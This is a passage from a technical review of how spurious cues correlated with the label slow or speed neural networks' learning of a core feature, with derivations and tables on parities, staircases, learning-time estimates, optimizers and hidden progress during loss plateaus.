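The third view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a new last layer can eventually recover the core feature. The domino results at ρ = 0.95 and 0.99 support this for networks trained from random weights, and so do the Boolean runs with unlimited examples. The second is that it can do so as early as it could without the cue. Testing this requires measuring decoded core correlation throughout training from random weights and comparing the curve with the one at ρ = 0.5. A single measurement after 500 epochs cannot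 reveal a delay, because a network that learned the core feature late would have had time to catch up.

One of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments comes closer because it stopped after five epochs. They trained a small network from random weights to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with a usual colour. If colour and class were uncorrelated, 20% of the digits would have their class's usual colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

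| Share of digits in their usual colour | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.5% | not reported |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Retraining undid most of the harm, but after equal training the hidden layers held less of the core feature when the cue was stronger. The shortfall was small at cue strengths up to 95% and about 14 points at 99.5%. There are no later measurements to show whether this was a delay or a permanent loss.

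The theory of Qiu and colleagues also contradicts the second claim. Their factor of 4ρ(1 − ρ) reduces the gradient on the hidden weights of the core neurons, so the hidden layer learns more slowly, and new output weights cannot make up for that delay. This is compatible with retraining helping most early on, because the hidden layer can have learned more of the core feature than the output uses and still have learned less than it would have without the cue.

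*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) contains a stronger theoretical result. In its model, gradient descent quickly aligns the hidden weights of a two-layer convolutional network with the cue, while their alignment with the core feature barely changes. Each feature in this model is a single direction in the input, so a new last layer may be able to recover the core feature from nearly random hidden weights. It could not do so for a high-degree parity, where the hidden layer first has to find the relevant bits.

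## When a cue helps and when it hinders

There is good evidence that easy features correlated with the label can delay the learning of harder ones, and also that they can speed it up. The two results come from different kinds of data. Qiu and colleagues compute the cue from bits that the core feature never uses, whereas a staircase function builds its easy terms from the same bits as its hard ones. For parities, a good approximation is that a cue helps if it shares inputs with the core feature and hinders if it does not. This rule leaves out a drawback that every cue has, and it fails for some other kinds of data.

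### What a cue adds to the label's correlations

Take any set S of bits and multiply them together. On uniformly random bits, the core function's correlation with this product is its Fourier coefficient, written f̂_c(S), and the cue's is f̂_s(S). Qiu and colleagues prove that when cue and label agree at rate ρ,

average of y · (product of the bits in S) = f̂_c(S) + (2ρ − 1) · f̂_s(S).

The earlier calculation of the first gradient step used the same rule, so the core function plus 2ρ − 1 times the cue is a useful stand-in for the real task. We call this sum the "effective target".

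If the cue uses separate bits, its Fourier coefficients are zero for every product that contains a core bit, so it adds signal only on its own bits. The core bits taken alone also stay uniformly random, so their statistics can't be used to identify them.

Qiu and colleagues prove the identity for a cue and core feature that use separate bits, but the algebra requires only that the cue and the core function agree on exactly half of all possible strings. The identity therefore also holds for many cues that share bits with the core feature.

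### Two cues for the same four-bit parity

The following two cases are illustrative calculations, not published experiments. In both, the label is x1x2x3x4, the input has 101 bits, and the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time.

- In case A the cue is x5, and the effective target is x1x2x3x4 + 0.8·x5.
- In case B the cue is x1x2, and the effective target is x1x2x3x4 + 0.8·x1x2.

The cue in case B matches the label exactly when x3x4 = +1. At an agreement rate of ρ = 0.9, x3 and x4 are therefore equal in 90% of the strings, and x3x4 has mean 2ρ − 1 = 0.8.

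The majority-function coefficients from the earlier gradient calculation give the size of the first gradient on a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1:

| Weight on | Case A (cue x5) | Case B (cue x1x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.0004 | 0.0314 |
| x3 and x4 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| x5 | 0.4 | 0.0003 |
| each other bit | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

In case A, the gradients on the core bits are the same as with no cue. In case B, the gradient on x1 and x2 is about 78 times larger than in case A, so the network finds half of the core feature early. The cue does not directly help the network learn x3 and x4, whose gradient exceeds that of the irrelevant bits by about 0.0004 in both cases.

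Once a network has learned x1x2, it can learn x3 and x4 more easily. It can compute x1x2 with neurons whose weighted sums are x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and the negatives of these. The neuron with the sum x1 + x2 is exactly at its activation threshold whenever x1 and x2 differ, which happens on half of all strings. On those strings, its small weights on the other bits decide whether it is active. The gradient on its x3 weight is then proportional to its x4 weight, and the gradient on its x4 weight is proportional to its x3 weight, so the two grow together as they would for a two-bit parity. In a neuron whose weights on the core bits are all still small, the gradient on the x3 weight is proportional to the product of three small weights, which is far smaller.

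A neuron that has learned the cue in case A offers no such route, because its large weight on x5 keeps its weighted sum away from the cut-off on every string. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a formula for the early push on a neuron's core weights when the core feature is a two-bit parity and the cue is one separate bit. The push is proportional to the probability that the neuron's other inputs, including the cue, leave its weighted sum close enough to the cut-off for the core bits to matter. This probability becomes very small once the cue weight is large.

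The two cases differ in their leap, the largest number of new bits a learner must find at once. In case A, a learner that knows x5 must still find four bits together, so the leap stays at 4. In case B, the learner finds x1 and x2 first, then x3 and x4, so the leap of the effective target is 2. If the conjectured learning times for uniform bits applied here, a leap of 4 among 100 bits would take about a million steps and a leap of 2 about a hundred, ignoring constants.

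### The cost of a cue that helps

The cue in case B also removes error that would otherwise drive learning. This is easiest to see with the squared loss. The best prediction from x1x2 alone is (2ρ − 1)·x1x2, which leaves the error

x1x2 · (x3x4 − (2ρ − 1)).

The average square of this error is 1 − (2ρ − 1)² = 4ρ(1 − ρ), which is the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained. A cue reduces the core gradient by the same factor under the logistic loss. The logistic-loss derivation also applies to case B, because it too requires only that the cue and core function agree on half of all strings.

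So the same agreement rate has two opposite effects. It strengthens the signal on x1 and x2 and weakens the signal that remains for x3 and x4:

| ρ | Strength of x1x2 in the effective target, 2ρ − 1 | Remaining core gradient, 4ρ(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A cue of this kind should therefore help most at moderate agreement rates. At 0.99, the network would find x1 and x2 quickly and then have very little error left for learning x3 and x4. In case A, the cue reduces the error in the same way but has no benefit to make up for it.

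An ordinary staircase does not have this problem. With uniform bits, the terms of x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 are uncorrelated, so under the squared loss, fitting x1 does not weaken the signal from the other two terms. Learning x1 still helps the network learn those terms because they share that bit.

### How far the leap count can be trusted

The leap result of Abbe and colleagues assumes uniform inputs, but in case B the inputs are not uniform because x3 and x4 are usually equal. The effective target is exact for the first gradient step, when the network outputs 0 on every string. The fall from 4 to 2 is a reasoned guess about training rather than a theorem, because later gradients also depend on the network's outputs, averaged over non-uniform inputs.

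Some theory also covers non-uniform inputs. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) work out how many gradient-like queries a learner needs to find the relevant bits when the bits may be biased but are independent of one another. The number depends strongly on the loss, and learning with the squared loss can take many more queries than with some others. This theory doesn't cover Case B either, because x3 and x4 depend on each other. It would cover a cue made of three core bits, x1x2x3. That cue agrees with the label exactly when x4 = +1, so the sampler would only have to make x4 positive 90% of the time, and the bits would stay independent. The learner would find three bits and then one more, so the leap would be 3.

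Biasing every bit can lower the leap further. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) reports that most functions of a few bits have leap 1 when the bits have random biases, and that a two-layer network can learn them in a number of steps proportional to the number of input bits.

In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network of 128 ReLU neurons with Adam on a five-bit parity among 128 bits. Training failed with uniform bits, but when each bit was +1 with probability 0.6, the network learned the parity perfectly. The bias creates weak cues out of the core feature's own bits, because the product of any four of the five relevant bits now matches the label 60% of the time. Each relevant bit on its own has a correlation of only 0.0016 with the label. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz emphasise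 these single-bit correlations, but the experiment does not show which of the many partial products the network used.

Their theorem concerns circuits of two-input gates arranged in a tree, trained layer by layer. It guarantees that training succeeds if every gate that affects the output correlates strongly enough with the label. Case B meets this condition only in part, because the product x1x2 has correlation 0.8 with the label, while x3x4 and all the single bits have correlation 0.

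### Where shared inputs are the wrong test

When the cue and the core feature are both staircases on separate bits, each has an easy first bit. The learner therefore finds bits one at a time with or without the cue, and the leap is 1 either way. No term contains bits from both staircases, so learning the cue's bits does not lead the learner to the core feature's bits. The delay that Qiu and colleagues measured in such runs must therefore come from the error that the cue removes, not from a harder search.

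The same identity explains why these networks learn parts of both features at the same time. Each term of a 14-term staircase has a correlation of 0.21 with the label. For a 7-term staircase the correlation is 0.31, but it falls to 0.25 when that staircase is the cue and the agreement rate ρ is 0.9. The cue's first bit is therefore only slightly more correlated with the label than the core feature's first bit, and it has no advantage when ρ is below about 0.84.

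Correlated latent variables are a counterexample to the shared-inputs test. In the data of Bardone and Goldt, the easy direction u speeds up the learning of the hard direction v even when the two are at right angles, because the correlation adds to the covariance a pattern that links them. Case A also has a new pattern, since x1x2x3x4x5 now has mean 0.8, but this pattern involves all four core bits at once, so the learner gets no intermediate step.

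Bardone and Goldt prove that the correlation shortens the search for v, but they analyse a correlation loss, 1 − y · output, under which an example's weight in the gradient does not depend on how confident the network already is about it. Their theorem therefore cannot show whether a cue would slow training under the logistic loss by reducing the error.

A cue that shares inputs with the core feature does not always help either. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to decide whether two points in a random network of 24 points and 24 links are connected. It passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but their tests indicate that it relied on shortcuts such as how many links each point has. That cue and the right answer both depend on the same list of links, but counting links does not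 show how to follow a path through them, and finding the relevant inputs was not the hard part of the task.

The same paper proposes a measure, the globality degree, that works for any input distribution. It is roughly the smallest number of inputs that together carry some information about the label. Leaving aside the measure's allowance for overall token counts, the four-bit parity scores 4 on uniform bits, case B scores 2 and case A scores 1. Case A ranks as easiest because the measure concerns only doing better than chance, and x5 alone is enough for that. The measure does not predict when a network will learn the core feature.

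Whether a cue helps is better judged by what a network can detect after learning it than by whether it shares inputs with the core feature. The cue helps if learning it makes some part of the core feature, smaller than the whole, detectable. It hinders by removing error that would have driven the learning of the rest. For parities, this rule reduces to counting shared bits. If the core parity has k bits, and the cue has s bits of which m are also core bits, the leap of the effective target is the larger of s and k − m, as long as s is less than k. A cue that shares no bits leaves the leap at k, so it only hinders learning.

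### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some correlated features are benign and informative about the core feature. Their sampler would need only a small change to test this. The core feature could be x1x2x3x4 throughout, with three alternative cues that are all two-bit parities:

| Cue | Bits shared with the core feature | Leap of the effective target |
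|---|---|---|
| x5x6 | 0 | 4 |
| x1x5 | 1 | 3 |
| x1x2 | 2 | 2 |

The cues are almost equally easy to learn, so any large difference in the time to learn the core feature would come from the overlap. Researchers would train on fresh examples with the logistic loss and vary ρ from 0.5 to 0.99. They would measure core correlation on uniform strings because every cue predicts the label in the training strings, where the cue x1x2 also makes x3 and x4 equal more often than not.

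If a cue affects learning only by reducing the error, the three curves of learning time against ρ should be about the same and rise with ρ. If bits shared between the cue and the core feature also help, the curve for x1x2 should fall below its starting value at moderate ρ and rise again as ρ approaches 1. Repeating the runs with more irrelevant bits would also test the leap count, since the advantage of x1x2 over x5x6 should grow with the size of the input.

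## How long the delay lasts

A cue that shares no bits with the core feature can only slow learning down. Once learned, the cue multiplies the core gradient by 4ρ(1 − ρ), so as a first estimate, SGD needs 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)) times as many steps to make the same progress.

The table applies the formula to a core feature that takes 100 epochs to learn at ρ = 0.5, with a cue that the network learns in the first epoch. The network then does the remaining work, which would take 99 epochs at ρ = 0.5, at the reduced speed. The table's values are estimates, not measurements.

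| ρ | Early slowdown, 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)) | Estimated epochs to learn the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 104 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 119 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 276 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 522 |
| 0.99 | 25 | about 2,500 |

Sampling noise gives the same factor. As calculated earlier, at ρ = 0.9 a network needs about 2.8 times as many examples per step to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. Taking 2.8 times as many steps works equally well, because over T steps a weight's useful movement grows in proportion to T and its random movement only in proportion to √T.

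### How the slowdown eases

The early factor assumes that the core part of the network still outputs zero. As that part becomes confident, the cue costs less. Suppose that the core part outputs the core feature multiplied by γc and the cue part outputs the cue multiplied by γs. Leaving out a factor of two, the loss that Qiu and colleagues write down is

ρ · log(1 + e^(−γc−γs)) + (1 − ρ) · log(1 + e^(−γc+γs)).

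For any given γc, the best γs is the one at which the majority and minority groups push equally hard:

ρ / (1 + e^(γc+γs)) = (1 − ρ) / (1 + e^(γc−γs)).

The two sides add up to the core gradient, which is therefore 2ρ / (1 + e^(γc+γs)). Without a correlated cue, the gradient at the same core margin would be 1 / (1 + e^γc). Qiu and colleagues plot the ratio of these two gradients and note that the slowdown is milder later in training. They do not state where the ratio ends up, but this follows from the equations above. When γc is large, the 1s in the denominators are negligible, and the condition on γs becomes

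ρ · e^(−γs) = (1 − ρ) · e^(γs), and therefore e^(γs) = √(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The ratio of the gradients then tends to 2ρ · e^(−γs) = 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), the square root of 4ρ(1 − ρ). The table gives the core gradient relative to its size without a cue.

| ρ | Core margin 0 | Core margin 2 | Core margin 4 | Limit, √(4ρ(1 − ρ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
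| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

At ρ = 0.99 the slowdown falls from 25-fold early in training to fivefold later. How much this helps depends on how long the network spends in each stage. A network learning a high-degree parity spends nearly all of its training time searching for the core bits, with a core margin near zero, so 25-fold is the better estimate. The calculation also assumes that the core part is equally confident on every input, which describes a staircase poorly because the network learns its terms one at a time.

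Core correlation, the usual yardstick for the delay, rises later still, because the network gets minority examples wrong until γc exceeds γs. Setting γc = γs in the condition above gives the core margin at which this happens:

γc = ½ · log((3ρ − 1) / (1 − ρ)).

The required core margin is about 1.0 at ρ = 0.8, 1.4 at 0.9 and 2.6 at 0.99. Without a cue, any positive core margin is enough. This requirement may help explain why Qiu and colleagues' parity runs improved so slowly at ρ above 0.9, even after the network had begun to learn the core feature.

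### Why the delay seems to start near ρ = 0.8

Learning time rises sharply above ρ = 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggested that this happens because the cue's gradient must first exceed the core feature's, and because very strong cues are harder to unlearn.

The formula for the first gradient step lets us check the overtaking hypothesis. For a cue of degree s and a core parity of degree c, the two gradients are (ρ − ½) · ξ_{s−1} and ½ · ξ_{c−1}, where ξ is a majority coefficient. They are equal when

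2ρ − 1 = ξ_{c−1} / ξ_{s−1}.

With 101 input bits, a 2-bit cue and a 6-bit core parity, the right-hand side is 1/3,201, so the cue's gradient is already larger than the core's at ρ = 0.5002. Even a 4-bit cue has the larger gradient once ρ exceeds about 0.515. The initial gradient gap therefore can't explain a threshold near 0.8 for easy cues.

The shrinking core gradient can explain why the delay stays small until the cue is strongly correlated with the label. The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) equals 1 − (2ρ − 1)², where 2ρ − 1 is the correlation, so a weak correlation barely reduces the gradient. At ρ = 0.6 the correlation is 0.2, and the gradient shrinks by 4%. In the first table above, the estimated learning time rises by 56 epochs between ρ = 0.5 and 0.8, by 120 between 0.8 and 0.9, and by more than 2,200 between 0.9 and 0.99. This curve has no threshold, but it could easily look flat up to about 0.8,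 because a delay of 4% (at ρ = 0.6) or 19% (at ρ = 0.7) is hard to see in parity runs whose learning times depend heavily on the random starting weights. Qiu and colleagues call the formula consistent with their experiments but do not compare predicted and measured learning times directly, so the agreement is only in the shape of the curve.

Cues close in degree to the core feature are a different matter. The parity experiments used 20 input bits. The majority formula needs an odd number, so the next table uses 21, with a 10-bit core parity:

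| Degree of the cue | ρ at which the cue's initial gradient overtakes the core feature's |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.77 |

The last figure is rough, because with so few bits the contributions to irrelevant weights are no longer small. Subtracting them moves it to about 0.82. Either way, the network learns an 8-bit cue first only when ρ is above roughly 0.8. Below that, the core feature has the stronger gradient, and the cue has little chance to remove error before the core feature is learned. Staircases behave similarly. As calculated earlier, the first bit of a 7-term cue has no advantage over the first bit of a 14-term core feature until ρ is about 0.84.

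The overtaking hypothesis is therefore plausible for hard cues and staircases, while the shrinking gradient is the better explanation for easy parity cues. Both happen to produce a bend in about the same place.

The same numbers give an estimate of the delay from a hard cue. At ρ = 0.9, the 8-bit cue has about 1.5 times the core feature's initial gradient. If learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, the network learns this cue by epoch 67 of a task that would take 100 epochs without a cue. The last third of the core feature's learning then runs at 0.36 of its normal speed, so the total is about 159 epochs, compared with 276 for the very easy cue. A cue nearly as complex as the core feature can therefore still cause a sizeable delay, in part because two extra bits add much less difficulty with 20 inputs than with 101. This estimate ignores competition between the two features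 while the network is learning both, which could lengthen the delay further.

### A crossing time for a two-bit core feature

Each of these estimates is a baseline learning time multiplied by a factor. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead derive an explicit time at which the core feature overtakes the cue. In their task, the core feature is a two-bit parity and the cue is a single bit. Their proof for this task does not cover a constant ρ, so they use an idealized model with one representative neuron.

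The neuron has a core weight of size u, a cue weight of size v and an output weight whose size always equals v. Its margin is v(v + u) on majority examples and v(u − v) on minority examples. The model then runs as follows:

1. The core weight starts out negligible and the cue weight grows until v² = γ*, where γ* = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). This is the confidence of the best predictor that knows only the cue.
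2. At that point the total push on the core weight is 2ρ(1 − ρ), as in the derivation of the early slowdown.
3. The growth of u is also proportional to u itself and to the square of the output weight, which is γ*. So u grows exponentially at the rate R = 2ρ(1 − ρ)γ*.
4. If u starts at w0, it reaches the size of the cue weight, √γ*, after a time

τ* = log(√γ* / w0) / R.

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The crossing is also the point at which the margin on minority examples turns positive, so it marks the moment the network starts to get them right. With w0 = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

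| ρ | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 21.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 59.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, which LaBonte and Muthukumar use in several simulations, the crossing happens after about 250 steps at ρ = 0.9 and about 1,180 steps at ρ = 0.99.

The formula makes sense only for strong cues. The rate R is highest at ρ of about 0.82 and falls as ρ approaches 0.5, so the formula wrongly predicts a longer crossing time at 0.6 than at 0.9. A weak cue should cause almost no delay. The error comes from assuming that the output weight always matches the cue weight. Under that assumption, a weak cue keeps the neuron's output weight small, which slows the growth of the core weight. In a real network without a cue, the output weight would grow along with the core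 weight.

Because of the same rule, the formula probably underestimates the delay caused by very strong cues. From ρ = 0.9 to 0.99, the early slowdown grows about ninefold but τ* grows less than fivefold, because the stronger cue gives the neuron a larger output weight, which then speeds up the growth of the core weight. This happens only if one neuron carries both features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with constant ρ, the neurons split into separate groups for the cue and the core feature, as they did in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, so the cue would not increase the output weights of the neurons that learn the core feature.

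LaBonte and Muthukumar note that τ* leaves out the time the cue weight takes to settle, which they estimate as roughly log(√γ* / v0) / (ρ − ½), where v0 is the initial cue weight. With v0 = 0.01, this adds about 12.5 time units at ρ = 0.9 and 11 at ρ = 0.99, bringing the totals to about 25 and 70. A further correction, which depends on ρ but not on the initial weights, arises because the growing core weight feeds back on the margins shortly before the crossing.

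In the simulations with weaker cues, several neurons picked up the core feature around step 500, or 25 units. This matches the formula only loosely. The simulated neurons start with weight vectors of length 0.01 spread over 100 directions, so the core part of each is nearer 0.001. Using 0.001 in both expressions raises the total at ρ = 0.9 to about 37 units. The formula still gets the order of magnitude right. It also shows that the starting weights matter, since making w0 ten times smaller adds about 6 units at ρ = 0.9 and 25 at ρ = 0.99.

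### Strong and weak features

So far the difficulty of a feature has meant its degree. In image data, a cue may also be stronger simply because it fills more of the picture or varies less. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine strength with agreement rate in one condition. In their theorem, the cue dominates early training if

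βs · (2ρ − 1) > βc,

where βs and βc are the strengths of the cue and the core feature. Under this condition there is an initial period in which the expected loss is below log 2, the value for a coin flip, on every majority example and above it on every minority example.

Rearranging the condition gives ρ > ½ + βc / (2βs). A cue ten times as strong as the core feature dominates when ρ is above 0.55, one twice as strong dominates when ρ is above 0.75, and one of equal strength never dominates. A threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a cue about 1.7 times as strong as the core feature. The condition has the same form as the comparison of initial gradients for parities, with feature strengths in place of majority coefficients.

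The condition determines which feature leads at the start, but not how long the lead lasts, because the theorem does not give the length of the initial period. The theorem also applies only to the neural tangent kernel regime, which can't describe the search for the bits of a parity. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so the condition is hard to check on a real data set in advance.

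To measure timing directly, researchers took the Waterbirds training images of land birds on land backgrounds and separated the bird from the background by hand. Every few epochs, they fed each part to the network separately. The network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

### A limited supply of examples

A delay of any length eventually ends if the model sees fresh examples at every step, but it may not end if the data set is fixed. The fixed sets that Qiu and colleagues used for parities hold only as much data as two and four epochs of online training. If a core feature takes longer than that to learn online, the model has to learn it from repeated passes over the same examples, and a spurious cue raises the number of examples needed by roughly the same factor as the early slowdown.

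Strong cues also leave few counterexamples. Among 20,000 examples, there are about 2,000 counterexamples at ρ = 0.9 but only 200 at ρ = 0.99. A network with 100 hidden neurons and 20 inputs has about 2,200 adjustable weights, so it may well be able to memorise 200 counterexamples individually. Once it has, they no longer produce the gradient that would have taught it the core feature. This would fit the severe damage that Qiu and colleagues report for parities on the fixed training sets once ρ passed 0.9.

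A fixed training budget has a similar effect even when examples are plentiful. A researcher who trains for ten times the usual learning time would see the core feature appear at ρ = 0.95, where early learning is about 5 times slower. At ρ = 0.99, where it is 25 times slower, they would probably conclude that the network can't learn the core feature at all.

### The optimizer

The slowdown factors above assume SGD. How much of the slowdown Adam removes depends on what makes up the typical gradient size by which it divides each step. A rough calculation separates three cases:

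- If the gradients are nearly free of noise, the division cancels the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) completely, and the cue causes no slowdown of this kind.
- If noise makes up most of each gradient but the useful movement still sets the pace, Adam divides by the noise, which has shrunk only to √(4ρ(1 − ρ)). The slowdown is then the square root of the SGD figure, about 1.7 at ρ = 0.9 and 5 at ρ = 0.99.
- If the network also has to wait for the useful movement to stand out from the random movement, the ratio of gradient to noise is what counts. Dividing both by the same number doesn't change that ratio, so Adam is as slow as SGD.

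Small batches and high-degree parities make the second and third cases more likely, because the gradient on the core bits is tiny compared with the noise in a batch of 64.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the optimizers also differ on a task with two informative input coordinates. One class forms a single cluster. The other forms two clusters, both offset from the first class along the first coordinate and on opposite sides of it along the second. A straight boundary that uses only the first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that uses both does better. With gradient descent, every neuron ends up pointing along the first coordinate, so the boundary is straight. Sign gradient descent, which is Adam with its averaging turned off, moves every weight by the same amount however small its gradient is. With this method, half of the neurons end up weighting the two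 coordinates equally, and the boundary bends.

This shows how equal-sized steps can stop a strong feature from crowding out a weaker one. But the theorem's setting is quite different from the delay problem. It has no spurious cue, because both coordinates carry real information about the class. It also assumes exact gradients, fixed output weights, and a loss under which confident examples contribute as much to the gradient as any others, so a cue could not shrink the core gradient.

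Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, in line with the staircase comparison described earlier. These accuracy comparisons show what a network has learned by a given point, not how many steps it took to learn it, so they don't measure the delay. The researchers also say they are not recommending one optimizer over the other in general.

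Measuring the delay under Adam would need a separate baseline at ρ = 0.5, because Adam can learn more slowly than SGD when there is no cue, as Zhang and Liu found on high-degree parities. On such a task, the cue might delay Adam less than it delays SGD, and Adam might still finish later.

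## What happens to the core feature while the cue dominates

The delay estimates in the previous section assume that the network keeps learning the core feature, only more slowly, while it relies on the cue. The training curves can't confirm this because, at ρ = 0.9, a network that has learned only the cue stays at 90% accuracy, with an almost constant loss, until the core feature begins to affect its output. Evidence of earlier progress has to come from the hidden weights.

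### The plateau

The best output for a network that knows only the cue has a confidence of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). Substituting this into the logistic loss gives the lowest average loss such a network can reach:

−ρ · log ρ − (1 − ρ) · log(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Accuracy on the plateau | Loss on the plateau (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.199 |
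| 0.99 | 99% | 0.056 |

At ρ = 0.99, the plateau looks much like the end of a successful training run.

Small improvements in learning the core feature are hard to see in the loss. At ρ = 0.9, each majority example has a loss of 0.105 and each minority example a loss of 2.303. The number of minority examples in a batch of 64 varies by chance, which moves the batch's loss by about 0.08 in either direction. If the core part of the network reaches a margin of 0.1 on every input, the expected loss falls by only about 0.018.

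Accuracy responds even later. As calculated earlier, at ρ = 0.9 the network gets minority examples wrong until the core part's margin reaches about 1.4. By then the loss has fallen from 0.325 to about 0.12, but accuracy is still 90% and core correlation is still 0. A new last layer fitted on balanced data could have used the core feature long before that point.

These figures are for the online setting. On a fixed data set, the network can memorise the minority examples, so training accuracy may reach 100% without any progress on the core feature. Barak and colleagues found a long delay even without a cue. Their 100-neuron network, trained with weight decay on small fixed sets of parity examples, first fitted the training data and learned the parity only much later, a pattern that researchers call grokking.

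### Progress behind a flat curve

Barak and colleagues' parity runs without a cue, described earlier, are evidence that SGD isn't searching at random while the loss is flat. In a random search, SGD would move the weights aimlessly until they happened to land on the relevant bits, which would also be consistent with a flat loss curve. But none of the million runs finished early, and adding neurons, up to three million, stopped reducing the learning time beyond a certain point. Under random search, each extra neuron would be another guess, so learning would have kept speeding up. The measured times on small problems also grew only as a power of the number of inputs, whereas the probability that random starting weights are close to a solution shrinks exponentially with that number.

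Barak and colleagues also proved that steady progress can produce a long plateau. Their proof uses an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs containing one relevant bit. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal, and their size v grows at a rate of v^(k−1). For k = 4, the relevant weights reach size v after a fraction 1 − 1/v² of the total learning time.

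The table applies this formula to blocks of 100 inputs. The accuracies are calculated from the chance that the irrelevant inputs in a block outweigh the relevant one.

| Share of the learning time elapsed | Size of the relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.03% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 50.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 99.7% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last 10% of the training time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a loss without the logistic function's saturation, so it doesn't predict the length of a real run. The plateau also depends on the architecture. Barak and colleagues found that the error fell steadily from the start in wide networks with the activation z^k, trained on large batches.

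### Measures of hidden progress

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer learning will take. The definition is loose. If an algorithm tried every subset of bits in a fixed order, a count of its steps would qualify. They looked at three more informative measures:

- **The weights on the relevant bits.** These grew during the plateau, and the loss fell only once they were larger than all the irrelevant weights.
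- **The Fourier gap**, which is the gradient signal that favours the relevant bits. In a single neuron with a sine activation, it tended to widen during training.
- **The largest change in any weight since the start of training.** Over enough steps, a consistent gradient moves a weight further than noise does, so the largest change eventually exceeds what noise alone would produce. It did so in their runs while the loss was still flat.

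Only the third measure works without knowing which bits are relevant. But a cue makes it much less useful, because the cue's weights grow first and the largest change then mostly reflects them. A researcher who knew the cue bits could leave them out and track the largest change among the rest, still without needing to know the core feature. This suggestion follows from the measure's definition but is untested.

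| Measure | What the researcher must know | Limitation when there is a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss and accuracy | nothing beyond the labels | flat during the plateau |
| Accuracy on the minority group | which examples contradict the cue | rises only after the core part outweighs the cue part |
| Decoded core correlation | how to build balanced data with correct labels | misses weak partial progress on a parity |
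| Weights on the core bits | which bits are core bits | no equivalent list of inputs for most image tasks |
| Fourier gap | which bits are core bits | exact calculation covers every possible input |
| Largest weight change | nothing | mostly reflects the cue |

A decoded core correlation near zero doesn't show that the hidden layer has made no progress. The hidden layer can favour the core bits slightly while a new last layer still decodes almost nothing from it, just as the idealised network above has only 50.5% accuracy after 90% of its learning time. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation on at most 2,000 examples, so its sampling error was at least about 0.02, which would hide smaller improvements.

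### What the weights do when a cue is present

Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons in networks trained at ρ = 0.9. When the cue was a 4-bit parity and the core feature was a 10-bit parity, one group of neurons developed large cue weights early, as the network learned the cue, and almost all of them kept these weights. The neurons that later computed the core feature did not show this early growth in cue weights. Their weights on the core bits grew gradually while the cue determined the network's predictions.

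The network therefore still makes some progress on the core feature during the plateau. If the core gradient is 0.36 times its normal size at ρ = 0.9, then 100 steps on the plateau do about as much for the core bits as 36 steps without a cue. This agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's model of a two-bit core feature, in which the core weight grows exponentially while the network still gets the minority examples wrong. But the neurons that have learned the cue probably contribute little to this progress. The evidence for gradual growth is mostly visual, since Qiu and colleagues plotted weights for selected neurons and random batches of neurons but did not measure how fast the core weights grew at different values of ρ.

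In the staircase runs, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this by tracking the network's correlation with each term, which requires knowing the terms in advance. The plateau calculation doesn't apply to these runs because it assumes a period when the network has learned all of the cue and none of the core feature.

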